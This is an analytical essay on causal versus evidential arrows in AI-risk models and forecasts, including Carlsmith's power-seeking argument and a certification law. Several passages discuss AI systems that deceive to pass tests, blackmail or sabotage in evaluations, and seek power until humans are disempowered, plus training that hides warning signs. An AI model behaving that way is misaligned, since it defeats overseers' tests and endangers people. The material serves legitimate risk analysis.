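| Incentives and deception by AI → deployment | 2 | Causal |
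| APS systems, deployment and difficulty of alignment → misaligned power-seeking | 3 | Causal, though the last is arguable |
| Warning shots and rapid growth in capability → society corrects problems | 2 | Causal |
| Society corrects problems and misaligned power-seeking → power-seeking scales up | 2 | Causal |
| Misaligned power-seeking → barriers to understanding, adversarial relations and higher stakes of error | 3 | Unclear, and at least one is probably backwards |

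On this count, 11 of the 22 arrows are causal. Another reader might classify a few arrows differently, but probably not the three into "APS systems". In the network, these are systems with "advanced capabilities, agentic planning, and strategic awareness", so a system that has all three features is an APS system by definition. The software still requires a probability of APS systems for each of the eight combinations of the three features. The definition determines all of these probabilities except the one for the case where all three features exist, because they might exist in different systems.

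These definitional arrows also take the place of the causal arrows that should lead into "APS systems". No other arrows lead into that box. The box called "incentives to build APS" leads only to deployment, so in this network weaker incentives would make companies less likely to deploy such systems but would have no effect on whether anyone builds them. The network shows that APS systems need the features that define them, but not what might delay them.

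The arrow from scaled-up power-seeking to human disempowerment gives disempowerment a probability of exactly 1 if the power-seeking scales up and exactly 0 if it doesn't. The first box describes power-seeking that grows until it permanently disempowers humanity, so the 1 follows from the wording, and the pair fails Woodward's condition. The 0 assumes that AI systems could not disempower humanity in any other way, which the wording does not guarantee. For example, people might gradually hand over control to systems that never sought it. The 0 may only reflect the focus of Carlsmith's argument on power-seeking, but someone who took both numbers to be true by definition would miss the assumption.

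The next arrow leads from disempowerment to existential catastrophe. *AMTAIR* uses a different verb for this step when it summarises the extracted argument. Capabilities "enable" power-seeking, which "enables" disempowerment, which "constitutes catastrophe". Carlsmith's sixth premise also uses "constitute", and his 95% for it is mostly a value judgement about whether such a future would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. A causal reading is possible, because the network describes the catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and AI systems might take control first and destroy that potential later. But the network also describes the disempowerment as permanent, so a later event could destroy little more of that potential.

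The three arrows into "alignment is difficult" come from general claims. One is that optimising for a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people want) breaks the proxy's connection with the intended goal. These claims are reasons to think that alignment is difficult, and they could also explain why it is, but they are not events that cause the difficulty. "Alignment is difficult" is also close to a timeless fact if it describes the problem developers face. It is easier to treat as a cause if it means that developers will lack a good method at a particular time, since research could change that.

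In the last row, misaligned power-seeking causes barriers to understanding, adversarial dynamics and the stakes of error, which is odd because Carlsmith discusses all three as reasons why making advanced AI safe is unusually hard. Difficulty in understanding how AI systems work surely more plausibly contributes to misaligned power-seeking than results from it. An AI system might hide its workings, but people already struggle to understand systems that aren't hiding anything. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, several arrows pointed backwards in Meyer's first attempt at extraction, and the final prompt seems not to have entirely fixed this.

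An arrow can make sense as a causal claim and still give a strange result when someone uses the network to update a credence. "Warning shots" has no parents here, and its only arrow leads to society's corrections. If warning shots help society correct its mistakes, learning of one should lower the probability of catastrophe in this network. The experts in the 2024 forecasting study raised their estimate instead. If they treated the warning shot as evidence of misalignment, the network would need an arrow from misalignment to warning shots to represent this.

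This network shows 22 arrows, 11 of them causal, but the causal arrows look just like the others. Jackson and colleagues' statement that Bayesian networks "make causal structure explicit" therefore applies to half of this network at best.

### Numbers that don't fit together

The published excerpt gives disempowerment a probability of 0.208. It gives catastrophe a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment happens and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of catastrophe should therefore be

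0.95 × 0.208 + 0 × 0.792 ≈ 0.20

The excerpt puts it at 0.05. The discrepancy probably arises because 0.208 is Carlsmith's credence in his first three premises together. Disempowerment is the fifth premise, and his credence in the first five together is 5.4%. Using that figure gives 0.95 × 0.054 ≈ 0.051, which matches the excerpt's total.

An excerpt in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* has the same problem. Its probability of disempowerment is 0.20, and its probability of catastrophe is 0.95 with disempowerment and 0.001 without it. These imply an overall probability of catastrophe of about 0.19, but the excerpt again has 0.05.

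The simple network that Meyer used to test the software has a similar error. It contains rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. It rains with probability 0.2, and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it doesn't:

P(sprinkler) = 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.322

The published table lists the probability of wet grass as 0.322 and that of the sprinkler as 0.448. The probability tables imply about 0.453 for wet grass, so the two figures seem to be swapped.

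These contradictions are possible because the software takes a stated overall probability for every box, including boxes with parents. A Bayesian network needs that number only for boxes without parents and can calculate the rest. The diagram labels each box with the stated number rather than the calculated one, so a user would see 0.21 for disempowerment and 0.05 for catastrophe, joined by a link of 0.95. *AMTAIR* counts the sprinkler example as coherent because the probabilities of each box's values add up to 1, but they would still add up to 1 if the figures were in the wrong boxes.

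The structure is also incomplete because the code skips any link on a line that isn't indented. This removes four of the 22 arrows from the table it produces, including the one from disempowerment to catastrophe. In that table, catastrophe has no parents or children, so nothing else in the network could affect it. The later excerpt with probabilities includes the arrow from disempowerment to catastrophe.

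These errors are easy to fix, and a reader can find them without deciding what the arrows mean, so correct arithmetic would not be evidence that the arrows are causal.

### Two readers of one paper

Meyer worried that the software might simply reproduce the builder's intuitions. *AMTAIR* reports a check in which Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, both experienced in formal logic and argument analysis, independently converted another paper by hand. They used *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), in which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen examine how existing kinds of AI might make other dangers worse. Each conversion took four to six hours.

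The two agreed almost perfectly on the core boxes and their relationships. Both identified the same four routes to greater risk: relations between states, the concentration of corporate power, stable repressive regimes and compromised political decision-making. Their probability estimates were much further apart, differing by as much as 30 percentage points for nuclear conflict given compromised political decision-making, among others. Both also struggled with social media recommender systems, which the paper links to several dangers in slightly different ways.

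Meyer concludes from this that structure and probability are separate problems, which seems right. If two readers working independently find the same boxes and connect the same pairs, the connections are probably in the paper and not just one reader's interpretation. That matters for a system meant to summarise other people's arguments.

The agreement is weaker evidence that the connections are causal, because both readers used AMTAIR's notation, in which an indented claim is a cause. A reader who saw one claim as evidence for another, or as part of its meaning, had to indent it in the same way, so their structures could match even if they had different relationships in mind. In van den Braak and colleagues' study, even people with legal training often disagreed about whether a link was explanatory or evidential.

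In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer considers a related objection, that different teams might make different design choices and get incompatible results. Meyer answers that similar structures and policy conclusions from different reasonable systems would demonstrate robustness. This is a good answer for choices that vary between systems, but not for an assumption they all share, such as that every link in an argument is a cause.

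A better test would give one group of readers the causal instructions and ask another group to look for reasons. If both groups drew the same arrows, the readers given the causal instructions would not be singling out causes. Any differences would show which arrows depend on the instructions. A third group could label each arrow as causal, support or definitional. The test would cost very little if language models extracted the arrows.

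### Facts that nobody can change

Of the models considered here, ASI-PATH comes closest to labelling its links. Barrett and Baum use vertical lines for the fault tree and horizontal arrows for influences, such as the effect of a review board on a research project. But they describe a lower box in the fault tree as "at fault for causing" the box above it, though many of the vertical lines aren't causal.

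For example, the limits on AI takeoff fail if the limits on either a fast or a slow takeoff fail. Barrett and Baum explain that this is "simply because these are the two types of takeoff". A failure to limit a fast takeoff is itself a failure to limit takeoff, not a cause of one. Similarly, Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that keeps a superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, so if containment fails, the superintelligence gains the advantage by definition.

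They may go too far in the other direction with one horizontal arrow, from "AI confinement" to "AI escapes superintelligence containment". They write that this influence "follows from basic logic", since confinement is a type of containment. Anyone who confines an AI has therefore used containment, but whether the AI escapes also depends on how good the confinement is, which is a causal question. This arrow is one of the most useful in the model for someone designing safeguards.

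One of the six conditions for catastrophe is "superintelligence from AI takeoff is possible". If this means that the laws of physics permit a machine to improve itself to that point, it is a fact rather than an event. Barrett and Baum also mention a debate about whether humans are capable of building such a machine. Better education or tools could change that, so the box combines a physical fact with a human ability that people might improve. Splitting the box in two would show which part a policy could affect.

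Another condition, that the AI does not make its own goals safe, sounds like an event but may depend on a timeless fact. Some people have suggested that any sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative, for reasons that game theory could explain. If so, this holds for every such mind, whoever builds it.

A probability for a timeless fact therefore works differently from a probability for an event that might happen several times. Suppose an analyst has a credence of 0.5 that superintelligence is possible, and thinks that if it is, each of three independent projects has a 0.4 chance of building it. The probability that at least one succeeds is

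0.5 × (1 − 0.6³) = 0.39

Each of the three projects, taken alone, has a 0.2 chance of success. Treating those chances as independent gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, which is too high because all three projects fail if superintelligence is impossible. A fault tree handles this correctly if it has one box for whether superintelligence is possible and a separate box for each project. This is a good reason to keep timeless facts in a model even though nobody can act on them.

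ASI-PATH also links loss of control to catastrophe differently from Carlsmith's argument. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that a superintelligence able to dominate the world is not a catastrophe unless it also acts unsafely. In their model, catastrophe is a separate event that safe goals could prevent even after humans lose control. In Carlsmith's argument, disempowerment is most of the catastrophe. An arrow between two boxes with much the same names can therefore be causal in one model and definitional in another, depending on how the modellers define "catastrophe".

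### Premises and hypotheses

Carlsmith's original argument has no arrows between its premises, so a reader who draws them is adding to it. The premises are also different kinds of claims. The first concerns what will be possible and affordable by 2070, and the third compares the difficulty of building two kinds of systems. Only the fourth and fifth clearly describe events, and the sixth evaluates the result.

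Summarising a premise can easily change what kind of thing it describes. Carlsmith's first premise is that people will be able to build APS systems, but the matching box in the extracted network is about the systems themselves. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* restates the argument in a list and again in footnotes to the list. The footnotes replace the premise about incentives, which is a standing condition, with the event that people will deploy misaligned systems, and give that event a probability of 0.70. The probabilities in the list multiply to 6.4% and those in the footnotes to 4.5%, but the chapter gives the total as 5% both times.

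MTAIR's arrows vary the most in meaning, as its team intended. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces an outline of MTAIR's plan, in which hypotheses lead to debated propositions, then to proposed research agendas, and finally to catastrophe scenarios. The chapter describes the whole path as causal influence, but only the last arrow is clearly causal, since a research agenda might prevent a catastrophe. A hypothesis about how intelligence works may be a reason to believe a proposition about AI progress, but it doesn't cause the proposition to be true.

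The table sorts selected links from all three models in the same way. Where the original has no arrows, as in Carlsmith's argument, each link runs from one premise to the next.

| Model | Link | Kind | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-PATH | Superintelligence is possible → a superintelligence gains a decisive advantage | Timeless fact as a condition | Part of the box concerns human ability, which can change |
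| ASI-PATH | Limits on fast takeoff fail → limits on takeoff fail | Definitional | None |
| ASI-PATH | Review boards → a project creates a seed AI | Causal | None |
| ASI-PATH | Confinement → the AI escapes | Causal | Barrett and Baum treat the influence as logical |
| MTAIR | The neocortex is uniform → improving AI is easy | Support between timeless facts | The same principle might explain both |
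| MTAIR | AI is causing little disruption → advanced AI is not close | Support | None |
| MTAIR | Hardware progress → advanced AI arrives | Causal | News of hardware progress is also evidence |
| MTAIR | Safety research → misaligned AI is less likely | Causal | None |
| Carlsmith | APS systems are feasible → incentives are strong | Causal | Feasibility may be part of what makes an incentive strong |
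| Carlsmith | Incentives are strong → alignment is much harder | Partly definitional | The third premise mentions systems "attractive to deploy" |
| Carlsmith | Alignment is much harder → systems seek power and do great damage | Causal | The difficulty may be a standing fact |
| Carlsmith | Systems do great damage → humans are disempowered | Causal | The disempowerment is the same power-seeking at a larger scale |
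| Carlsmith | Humans are disempowered → existential catastrophe | Definitional | Some of the harm might come later |

Several of the doubts come from boxes that overlap in meaning, and the extracted version of Carlsmith's argument has another example. Its box for misaligned power-seeking refers to "deployed AI systems", so nobody could set deployment to "withhold" and misaligned power-seeking to "true". Strictly speaking, the pair fails Woodward's condition, even though deploying a system plainly affects what it can do. Removing the word "deployed" would solve the problem and let the box also cover systems that seek power inside the company before release.

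### Where the mixture does no harm

Someone who only wants a credence in catastrophe can use a network with all three kinds of arrow, as long as its probabilities are coherent. A definition enters the calculation in the same way as very reliable information.

Definitional arrows are also harmless when they come after the event someone wants to change. Suppose a safeguard halves the probability that power-seeking scales up, from 5.4% to 2.7%. In Carlsmith's network, this halves the probability of disempowerment, which in turn halves the probability of catastrophe, from about 5.1% to 2.6%. A safeguard does not change what words mean, so definitional arrows satisfy the invariance assumption better than most causal arrows do.

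Definitional boxes cause trouble when someone uses the network to decide where to act. *AMTAIR* suggests that strategic analysts ask which nodes, if changed, would most affect the outcome. In the published excerpt, setting disempowerment to "false" reduces the probability of catastrophe to 0, so disempowerment would rank first. But advice to prevent the disempowerment of humanity only restates the goal. Without the definitional boxes, the list would be shorter and would begin with things people might do, such as withholding a system or correcting problems early.

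Merging boxes is usually the simplest fix. "Power-seeking scales up" and "humans are disempowered" could become one box without changing the result if the 0 is right. If the 0 is wrong, the modeller should keep "humans are disempowered" and add its other possible causes. "APS systems" should stay, but with arrows from things that would lead people to build them, such as funding, cheaper hardware and strong incentives.

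A causal model can include timeless facts as long as arrows only lead out of them. A causal arrow into a timeless fact is a mistake, because nothing anyone does can change the fact. In MTAIR, an arrow from the uniformity of the neocortex to the ease of improving AI makes sense as a support arrow. If an extraction program copied that arrow into a network like AMTAIR's, it would mean that changing human brains would make AI easier to improve.

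## Whether a graph can predict the effect of a policy

The analyst in the three-claim example puts the probability of catastrophe at 6.8%. Warning signs in testing would raise it to 18.4%, and a clean test would lower it to 3.9%. Suppose the developer wants to reduce the risk. It could train the system not to show the warning signs without changing the system's goals, or it could find a way to make the system aligned.

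### Hiding the signs and removing the cause

Either option sets a variable from outside, so its effect depends on which factors remain once that variable's own factor is gone. In the causal graph, W ← M → C, hiding the signs removes P(W | M). The other two factors don't mention W, so the risk stays at 6.8%. Someone who mistook the support graph, W → M → C, for a causal one would remove P(W) instead, and would treat the 10% credence in misalignment after a clean test as something the developer had brought about:

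P(C | do(no W)) = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.039

| Action | Risk in the causal graph | Risk in the support graph, read causally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Hide the warning signs | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| Fake some warning signs | 6.8% | 18.4% |
| Make the system aligned | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The misreading doesn't change the last row because the arrow from misalignment to catastrophe points the same way in both graphs. But if the developer makes the system aligned, the probability that the test shows warning signs falls from 20% to 10% in the causal graph and stays at 20% in the other.

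What matters in general is which arrows lead into the box that someone sets. When every variable in a causal graph has a table, and Y is not a parent of X, the effect of setting X is

P(Y | do(X = x)) = the sum of P(Y | X = x, parents of X) × P(parents of X), over all values of the parents

Two graphs with the same joint distribution can therefore disagree about an action on X only if they give X different parents. Even then they may agree, as they do for M. For a chain, or any other graph with no colliders and only one path between any two boxes, it is enough to compare the first arrow on the path to the outcome from the box someone wants to set. If that arrow points away from the box in both graphs, they predict the same effect, even if other arrows are backwards. If it points away from the box in only one, that graph predicts an effect and the other predicts none.

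Misreading a graph can even lead to the wrong direction for an effect. The calculation above assumes that the developer ignores the test result. Suppose instead that it would withhold half of the systems that showed warning signs. The risk would be about 5.0%, and hiding the signs would raise it to 6.8%, because the developer would release misaligned systems it would otherwise have withheld. Reading the support graph causally still gives 3.9%, which wrongly implies that hiding the signs lowers the risk.

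### Training on the test

Anthropic has tried something similar on its Claude models, which it tests with fictional dilemmas where a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI behaving well in dilemmas like these. This cut the rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well cut the rate to about 3%, and training on more of these responses cut it to about 1%.

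Training on cases like the test did not reduce the misalignment found by separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. They had more success training on conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These conversations look much less like the test, yet they improved the test score as much as a data set of test-like cases 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better on the audits.

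In the three-claim example, an audit like this would be a second warning sign that depends on misalignment but not on how the developer trained for the first test. Suppose it has the same probabilities as the first sign, so it finds a problem 20% of the time. In the causal graph, hiding the signs on the first test leaves this figure at 20%, while making the system aligned lowers it to 10%. If the support graph is read causally, it implies that hiding the signs would lower the figure to 15%. The audit can therefore help show what the training changed. Anthropic's results suggest that training on cases like the test mostly hid the signs, and that the advice conversations changed something broader.

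Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released, fits this pattern. Its training included cases like the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways. An audit is also just another test, so it will stop being a separate check if developers start training on cases like those in it.

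### A certification rule

Many policies only make something more or less likely, rather than setting a variable to a fixed value. *AMTAIR*, the thesis chapter about turning written arguments into networks, considers a law that would require developers to demonstrate a system's alignment before deploying it. It assumes the law would lower the probability that developers deploy a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2. The estimated risk of existential catastrophe then falls from about 5% to about 1.2%, a reduction of "75%±15%". The chapter presents this as an illustration of how such an evaluation might go.

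The inputs are poorly supported. The chapter attributes the 0.7 to Carlsmith, but none of his six premises has that probability. It also assumes that certification would be 80–90% effective, based on experience with regulations in other fields that it doesn't name. Reducing 0.7 by 80–90% gives 0.07 to 0.14. The chapter's range of 0.1 to 0.2 seems to come from subtracting the effectiveness from 1, as if developers would otherwise deploy every misaligned system. The last step is reasonable if the risk is proportional to the probability of deployment, in which case the chapter's range lowers the risk from 5% to between 0.7% and 1.4%.

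*AMTAIR* names Pearl's do-calculus as the mathematical framework for such changes, but the certification law keeps the table for deployment and changes one of its entries, which statisticians call a soft intervention. A do-operation that set deployment to "withhold" would remove the whole table and keep every system off the market, aligned or not. A modeller could represent the law as a do-operation by adding a box for it, with an arrow into deployment, and setting that box to "yes". Someone would still have to supply the 0.1 to 0.2, because no rule for manipulating graphs can produce a forecast of how developers and regulators would behave.

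The law, unlike hiding warning signs, acts on an arrow that is plausibly causal. Developers who discover that a system is misaligned have a reason not to deploy it, and a system usually has to be deployed before it can do much damage. The estimate depends on invariance, the assumption that the other probabilities stay the same. In particular, it assumes that the misaligned systems that pass certification are as dangerous, on average, as those that developers would deploy without the law.

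They may well be more dangerous. Suppose that half of the misaligned systems are obviously misaligned and half are deceptive, and that without the law developers would be equally likely to deploy either kind.

| | Obvious | Deceptive | All misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe if deployed | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Share that certification blocks | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Probability of catastrophe with certification | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0255 |

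The last row is for systems that developers would have deployed without the law. A network with a single box for misalignment contains only the right-hand column. It would keep the probability of catastrophe after deployment at 0.06, and so would predict that blocking 72.5% of misaligned systems cuts the risk by 72.5%. The true reduction is

1 − 0.0255 / 0.06 = 57.5%

If the risk started at 5%, the network would predict a fall to 1.4%, but the true figure would be 2.1%. About nine in ten of the misaligned systems that pass are deceptive, so the probability of catastrophe for a misaligned system that reaches the market rises from 0.06 to about 0.093.

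The prediction is wrong even if every arrow in this network is causal and every probability is correct for the world without the law. *AMTAIR* recommends repeating the calculation with a range of values, but varying the probability of deployment would not reveal the problem, because each run would keep the 0.06. The true reduction is outside the chapter's range of 60–90%. The chapter also suggests testing a policy in several experts' models, which would help if one of those models separated obvious from deceptive misalignment. Giving each kind its own box solves the problem here, because the law doesn't change how dangerous either kind is.

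Developers might also respond to the law. If they trained their systems to pass the certification test, as in Anthropic's first experiment, more of the misaligned systems might be deceptive. With three quarters of them deceptive instead of half, the reduction would be only 37%. But developers who expected certification might also take more care. If they built a third fewer misaligned systems as a result, and half of those were still deceptive, the reduction would be 72%, almost exactly what the single-box network predicted, but for a different reason. *AMTAIR* mentions that policies can affect technical development and corporate behaviour at the same time, but its example changes only deployment.

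### Warning events

Conditional forecasts, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of extinction risk with and without a warning shot, don't show whether preventing the event would reduce that risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, who named events that would change their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The team turned these events into 75 questions with precise criteria. It then collected detailed forecasts on a smaller set from eight superforecasters who thought the risk was low and eleven experts who thought it was high.

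One question was about an "administrative disempowerment" by 2030. An AI system freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year would count, as would one keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The experts put the probability of such an event at 37%. Their risk estimates of 31.6% if it happens and 14.3% if it doesn't are less solid than they look. Each expert saw only some of the questions, and five answered this one. McCaslin and colleagues calculated the average factor by which those five changed their estimates and applied it to the whole group's average risk of 17%. The results do not quite fit together:

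0.37 × 31.6% + 0.63 × 14.3% = 20.7%

The superforecasters raised their estimates by an average factor of 13.4, but one person accounts for nearly all of that. This forecaster gave the event a probability of 0.5% and thought it would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven, on average, did not change their estimates.

The study was designed to find informative questions, and the interviewers did not restrict people to causal relationships or ask which relationships were causal. Reading some of the relationships as causal would be absurd. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were 1.9 times higher if a panel of experts concludes that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap. Disbanding the panel would prevent that event without making anyone safer. Another event requires AI developers to try to disable or destroy an expensive system because it has sought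 power. The experts' risk estimate was 1.4 times higher if this happens by 2050 and 0.6 times as high if it doesn't. Developers could prevent this event by leaving such systems running, but that would not reduce the risk.

The superforecasters also lowered their estimate by a fifth when they assumed that no aligned AGI would exist by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters took this assumption as a sign that there would be no AGI of any kind. If so, the lower estimate would not be a good reason to give up on alignment.

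Preventing a warning event can even raise the risk. Suppose that AI systems are dangerous with probability 0.4. An administrative disempowerment then happens with probability 0.7 if they are dangerous and 0.15 if they aren't, which gives the experts' 37% overall. Suppose also that such an event frightens governments into taking precautions, so that it lowers the risk in both cases:

| | Risk if the event happens | Risk if it doesn't |
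|---|---|---|
| AI systems are dangerous | 40% | 50% |
| AI systems are not dangerous | 1% | 2% |

A forecaster with these credences would put the risk at 18.3% overall. Learning that the event had happened would raise the estimate to 30.5%, because it would make it much more likely that AI systems are dangerous, and learning that it had not happened would lower it to 11.1%. But a government that prevented the event without making AI systems less dangerous would also prevent the precautions:

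P(extinction | do(no event)) = 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 21.2%

The invented conditional forecasts roughly match the experts', so the published numbers can't rule out either this story or the opposite one, in which preventing the event would help.

McCaslin and colleagues plan a separate stage for such questions, in which forecasters directly predict how much each policy would reduce the risk. This distinction can easily be lost when someone else reuses the forecasts. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces some of the conditional questions from a forecasting platform and describes the answers as "counterfactual probabilities" that could be entered directly into AMTAIR's networks. The answers are conditional probabilities, and using them in a network whose arrows are meant to be causal would treat every warning event as a cause.

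### Betting on a decision

People have long argued about the same problem in prediction markets. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of its probability. In a conditional market, the organiser refunds all the bets unless some other event happens first. Around 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to guide decisions, and he later called their use by governments "futarchy". A company might run one market on its share price if it fires its chief executive and another if it doesn't, and then choose the option with the higher price.

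The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that conditional prediction markets estimate P(A | B), whereas decision-makers need P(A | do(B)). People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that vitamin D itself has little effect. A trader betting on whether a stranger will die would still be right to use the vitamin level. Likewise, a market might show a higher risk of nuclear war if a president imposes a no-fly zone, partly because imposing one would suggest that the president was feeling aggressive and might do other dangerous things.

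A forecast conditional on an AI certification law could mislead in the same way. Governments might be most likely to pass such a law after discovering that AI systems were dangerous. The estimated risk could then be higher with the law than without it, even if the law worked.

Promising to follow the market, so that only the prices affect the decision, does not always avoid this problem. Dynomight gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. At the end, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. A is more likely to land heads, but traders will pay more for B if they think they may find out which way it lands before the organiser chooses. If they learn that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get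 their money back, and if they learn that it always lands heads, they will win.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, set up this market and arranged for the truth about B to be revealed 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B's price soon rose to about 90%. The article compares the case to gerrymandering, a problem that a well-designed system can limit, and notes that the case requires unusually precise odds and a revelation at just the wrong time.

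Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices like this are badly biased. He attributes the bias to a particular order of events, in which traders set a price, new information appears, and only then does someone decide. In Bailey's market the bias did no damage, because traders knew the truth about B when the market closed. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which, each day, the market has a one in thirty chance of closing and an equal chance of revealing the truth about B. Now there is a 50% chance that the market closes first, in which case B has the higher price and the organiser flips it. If the truth comes out first, the organiser flips B only if it always lands heads. A contract on B is therefore worth

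0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ $0.74

The market can then close with the worse coin's contract priced higher. Here the worse coin is only one percentage point less likely to land heads, but the gap could be larger. If B had a 45% chance of being the all-heads coin, its contract would still be worth about 62 cents, and the organiser would choose it over a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

Hanson proposes adding a third option, "wait", and holding a new market just before each time a decision could be made. Traders would then know that no further information could affect which coin is chosen. He also recommends letting insiders trade, so that prices reflect what the decision-makers know, and announcing clearly when the decision will be made. In *Decision Selection Bias* he gives an example in which a market wrongly favours keeping a chief executive because the board knows more than the traders.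 He designed the example as a worst case and thinks such errors are rare.

Dynomight's more general result is that changing the payouts can't solve the problem as long as the organiser cancels bets when the price is too low. Two traders might disagree only about what would happen in cases where the organiser cancels. They would expect the same return from a contract, so they would bid the same amount even though they disagree about how good the option is.

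Hanson and Dynomight both have a point, and they disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Hanson agrees that conditional and causal estimates can differ, and Dynomight would like to see more conditional markets, provided people treat them like observational studies. Hanson's remedies may well work for a company that controls the timing of its own decision. They would be much harder to apply to AI policy, where governments have secret information and may act whenever there is a crisis. They hardly apply to warning events, since nobody decides whether one will happen. Markets on human extinction have the further problem that nobody could collect their winnings if it happened.

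### When conditioning gives the right answer

Conditional and interventional probabilities do sometimes agree. Pearl's back-door condition describes when observing X = x and setting X = x have the same bearing on Y, once certain other variables are known. Those variables must include no effects of X, and they must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. If Z is such a set, then

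P(Y | do(X = x)) = the sum of P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), over all values of Z

If no path needs blocking, Z can be empty and P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y | X = x). In the three-claim example, making the system aligned therefore gives a 1% probability of catastrophe, the same as the conditional probability for an aligned system. In the administrative disempowerment example, Z is whether AI systems are dangerous, and averaging over it gave the 21.2% figure.

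Forecasters could use this in a survey by asking for the risk with and without a warning event, then asking for both figures again on the assumption that AI systems are dangerous, and once more on the assumption that they aren't. McCaslin and colleagues have already asked superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of four events, so people can answer such questions, although it takes a lot of work. It is hard to know what else to include in Z. Political instability, for example, might make both an administrative disempowerment and a later catastrophe more likely, and if the survey left it out, the adjusted figure would still be misleading.

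Hanson's advice about insiders follows the same logic. A decision-maker's private information can affect both the decision and what traders should expect, which makes it a common cause. If the price already reflects everything that affects the decision, the common cause no longer distorts the comparison.

Randomising the decision also works, because a coin toss has no causes in common with the outcome. Hanson suggests that an organisation randomly reject only about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. A commenter asked whether the market would then have to pay out only on the random rejections, and a simple calculation suggests that it often would. If the organisation would accept 60% of proposals on their merits, it would randomly reject 3% of all proposals, in addition to the 40% it rejects anyway. Only about 7% of its rejections would then be random, so the price conditional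 on rejection would mostly reflect proposals rejected on their merits. The method works better just before a decision, when traders can already see that the proposal will pass unless it is randomly rejected.

Regulators could randomise some AI policies, for example by choosing at random which developers receive a surprise inspection. That would show within a few years how inspections affect reported incidents, but it would not show how they affect the risk of extinction.

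Some philosophers would question whether a decision needs the interventional probability. According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the action that would be the best news, so the right quantity is P(outcome | action). In causal decision theory, only the effects of the action matter. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an early statement of the objection to futarchy, therefore directs its criticism at agents who follow causal decision theory.

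An evidential decision theorist would still not advise the developer to hide the warning signs. The theorist would take into account everything the developer knows, including that any system would pass the test once the signs are hidden, so a clean result leaves the risk at 6.8%. Hiding the signs might suggest to outsiders that the developer had something to worry about, but the developer already knows its own reasons. For most policy questions, evidential and causal decision theory likewise lead to the same choice once the action has its own box in the graph.

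Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would also take a second box containing $1,000. As Price (2011) describes the dispute, people who take both boxes give priority to their causal beliefs and people who take one give priority to their evidential beliefs. Two AI companies that reason alike and decide in secret whether to cut their safety testing could face a similar problem. Neither company's choice affects the other's, but each company's choice is evidence of what the other will do. A causal decision theorist would ignore that evidence, while an evidential decision theorist would count it in favour of careful testing and could read the relevant probability from a belief network.

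### What research changes

Funders often hope that research will make a catastrophe less likely, but research that only measures something changes a credence and leaves the fact as it was. Before the test in the three-claim example, the analyst has a 20% chance of ending up at 18.4% and an 80% chance of ending up at 3.9%. The average is

0.2 × 18.4% + 0.8 × 3.9% = 6.8%

The analyst should therefore expect no change in the risk estimate on average, even though the test will probably lower it. A clean result lowers the estimate but doesn't make the system any safer.

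The test can reduce the risk if someone acts on the result. A developer that withholds every system with warning signs lowers the risk to

0.8 × 3.9% ≈ 3.1%

To show the benefit of testing, a causal graph needs a box for deployment, with an arrow into it from the test result. Testing helps only by changing the deployment decision, so a developer that releases its systems whatever the results gains nothing from testing them. Judging a safety team by whether the estimated risk goes down would also be a mistake, because it would reward reassuring results and could encourage the team to hide signs of danger. A better measure is how many decisions its findings improved.

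Research can also change the facts directly, by producing a method that makes systems more aligned. One project may do both. Kutasov and colleagues developed new training methods and audited the resulting models, but only the training could have changed how the models behave. A risk graph with a single box for "safety research" does not show this difference.

Studying a timeless fact, such as how easy AI is to improve, can change people's credence in it but not the fact itself. Publishing the study might still affect the risk, for instance by attracting investment that brings advanced AI sooner. The causal arrow would then start from the publication, and investors might react the same way even if the study's conclusion were false.

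## Whether the independence assumptions hold

Each missing arrow in a risk graph is an independence assumption, and a calculation depends on these assumptions as much as on the arrows. How one reads the graph determines what would make such an assumption true.

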